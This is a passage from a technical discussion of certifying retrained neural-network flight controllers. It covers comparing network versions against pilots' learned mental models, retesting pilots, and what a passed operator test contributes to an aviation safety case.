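Rushby suggested checking a pilot's mental model of one aircraft against the behaviour of another, such as an Airbus A320 against an A340, to find what conversion training should emphasise. Engineers could compare two versions of a network in the same way, using the old version as the user's mental model and the new one as the machine. Each mismatch would show where retraining the network has made a user's belief wrong.

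If engineers can prove that the new version of the controller has not moved the boundaries pilots learned, the old test results should still count. Without a proof, they can compare the two versions on saved flight conditions, but even if 200 randomly chosen conditions show no difference, up to 1.5% of conditions could still differ. Where a boundary has moved, the manufacturer should retrain pilots and test them again on that distinction. The new test takes 24 pilots, each answering four questions. They should have experience with the old version, because pilots who learned the old boundary have to unlearn it.

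A manufacturer that retrains its network every month could hardly test 24 pilots each time. It would do better to confine what pilots must know to conventional limits and modes outside the network, which retraining doesn't affect. A change plan for a medical device could similarly allow new weights only if every limit patients have learned stays the same.

### What a pass is worth in the safety case

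A pass would verify that trained operators can recognise particular conditions in a simulator at a stated error rate. This is enough to make a rule about operators' understanding enforceable for those conditions. A pass would not show that the explanations are faithful, that the hazard list is complete or that the network is safe.

A safety case that relies on pilots taking over also needs the results from the injected failures. Suppose those results support the same 5% bound on missed or late takeovers, and the network makes a dangerous error once per 10,000 hours. The bound on uncorrected errors would be one per 200,000 hours, which meets aviation's target for a major failure condition but is 50 times the limit for a hazardous one.
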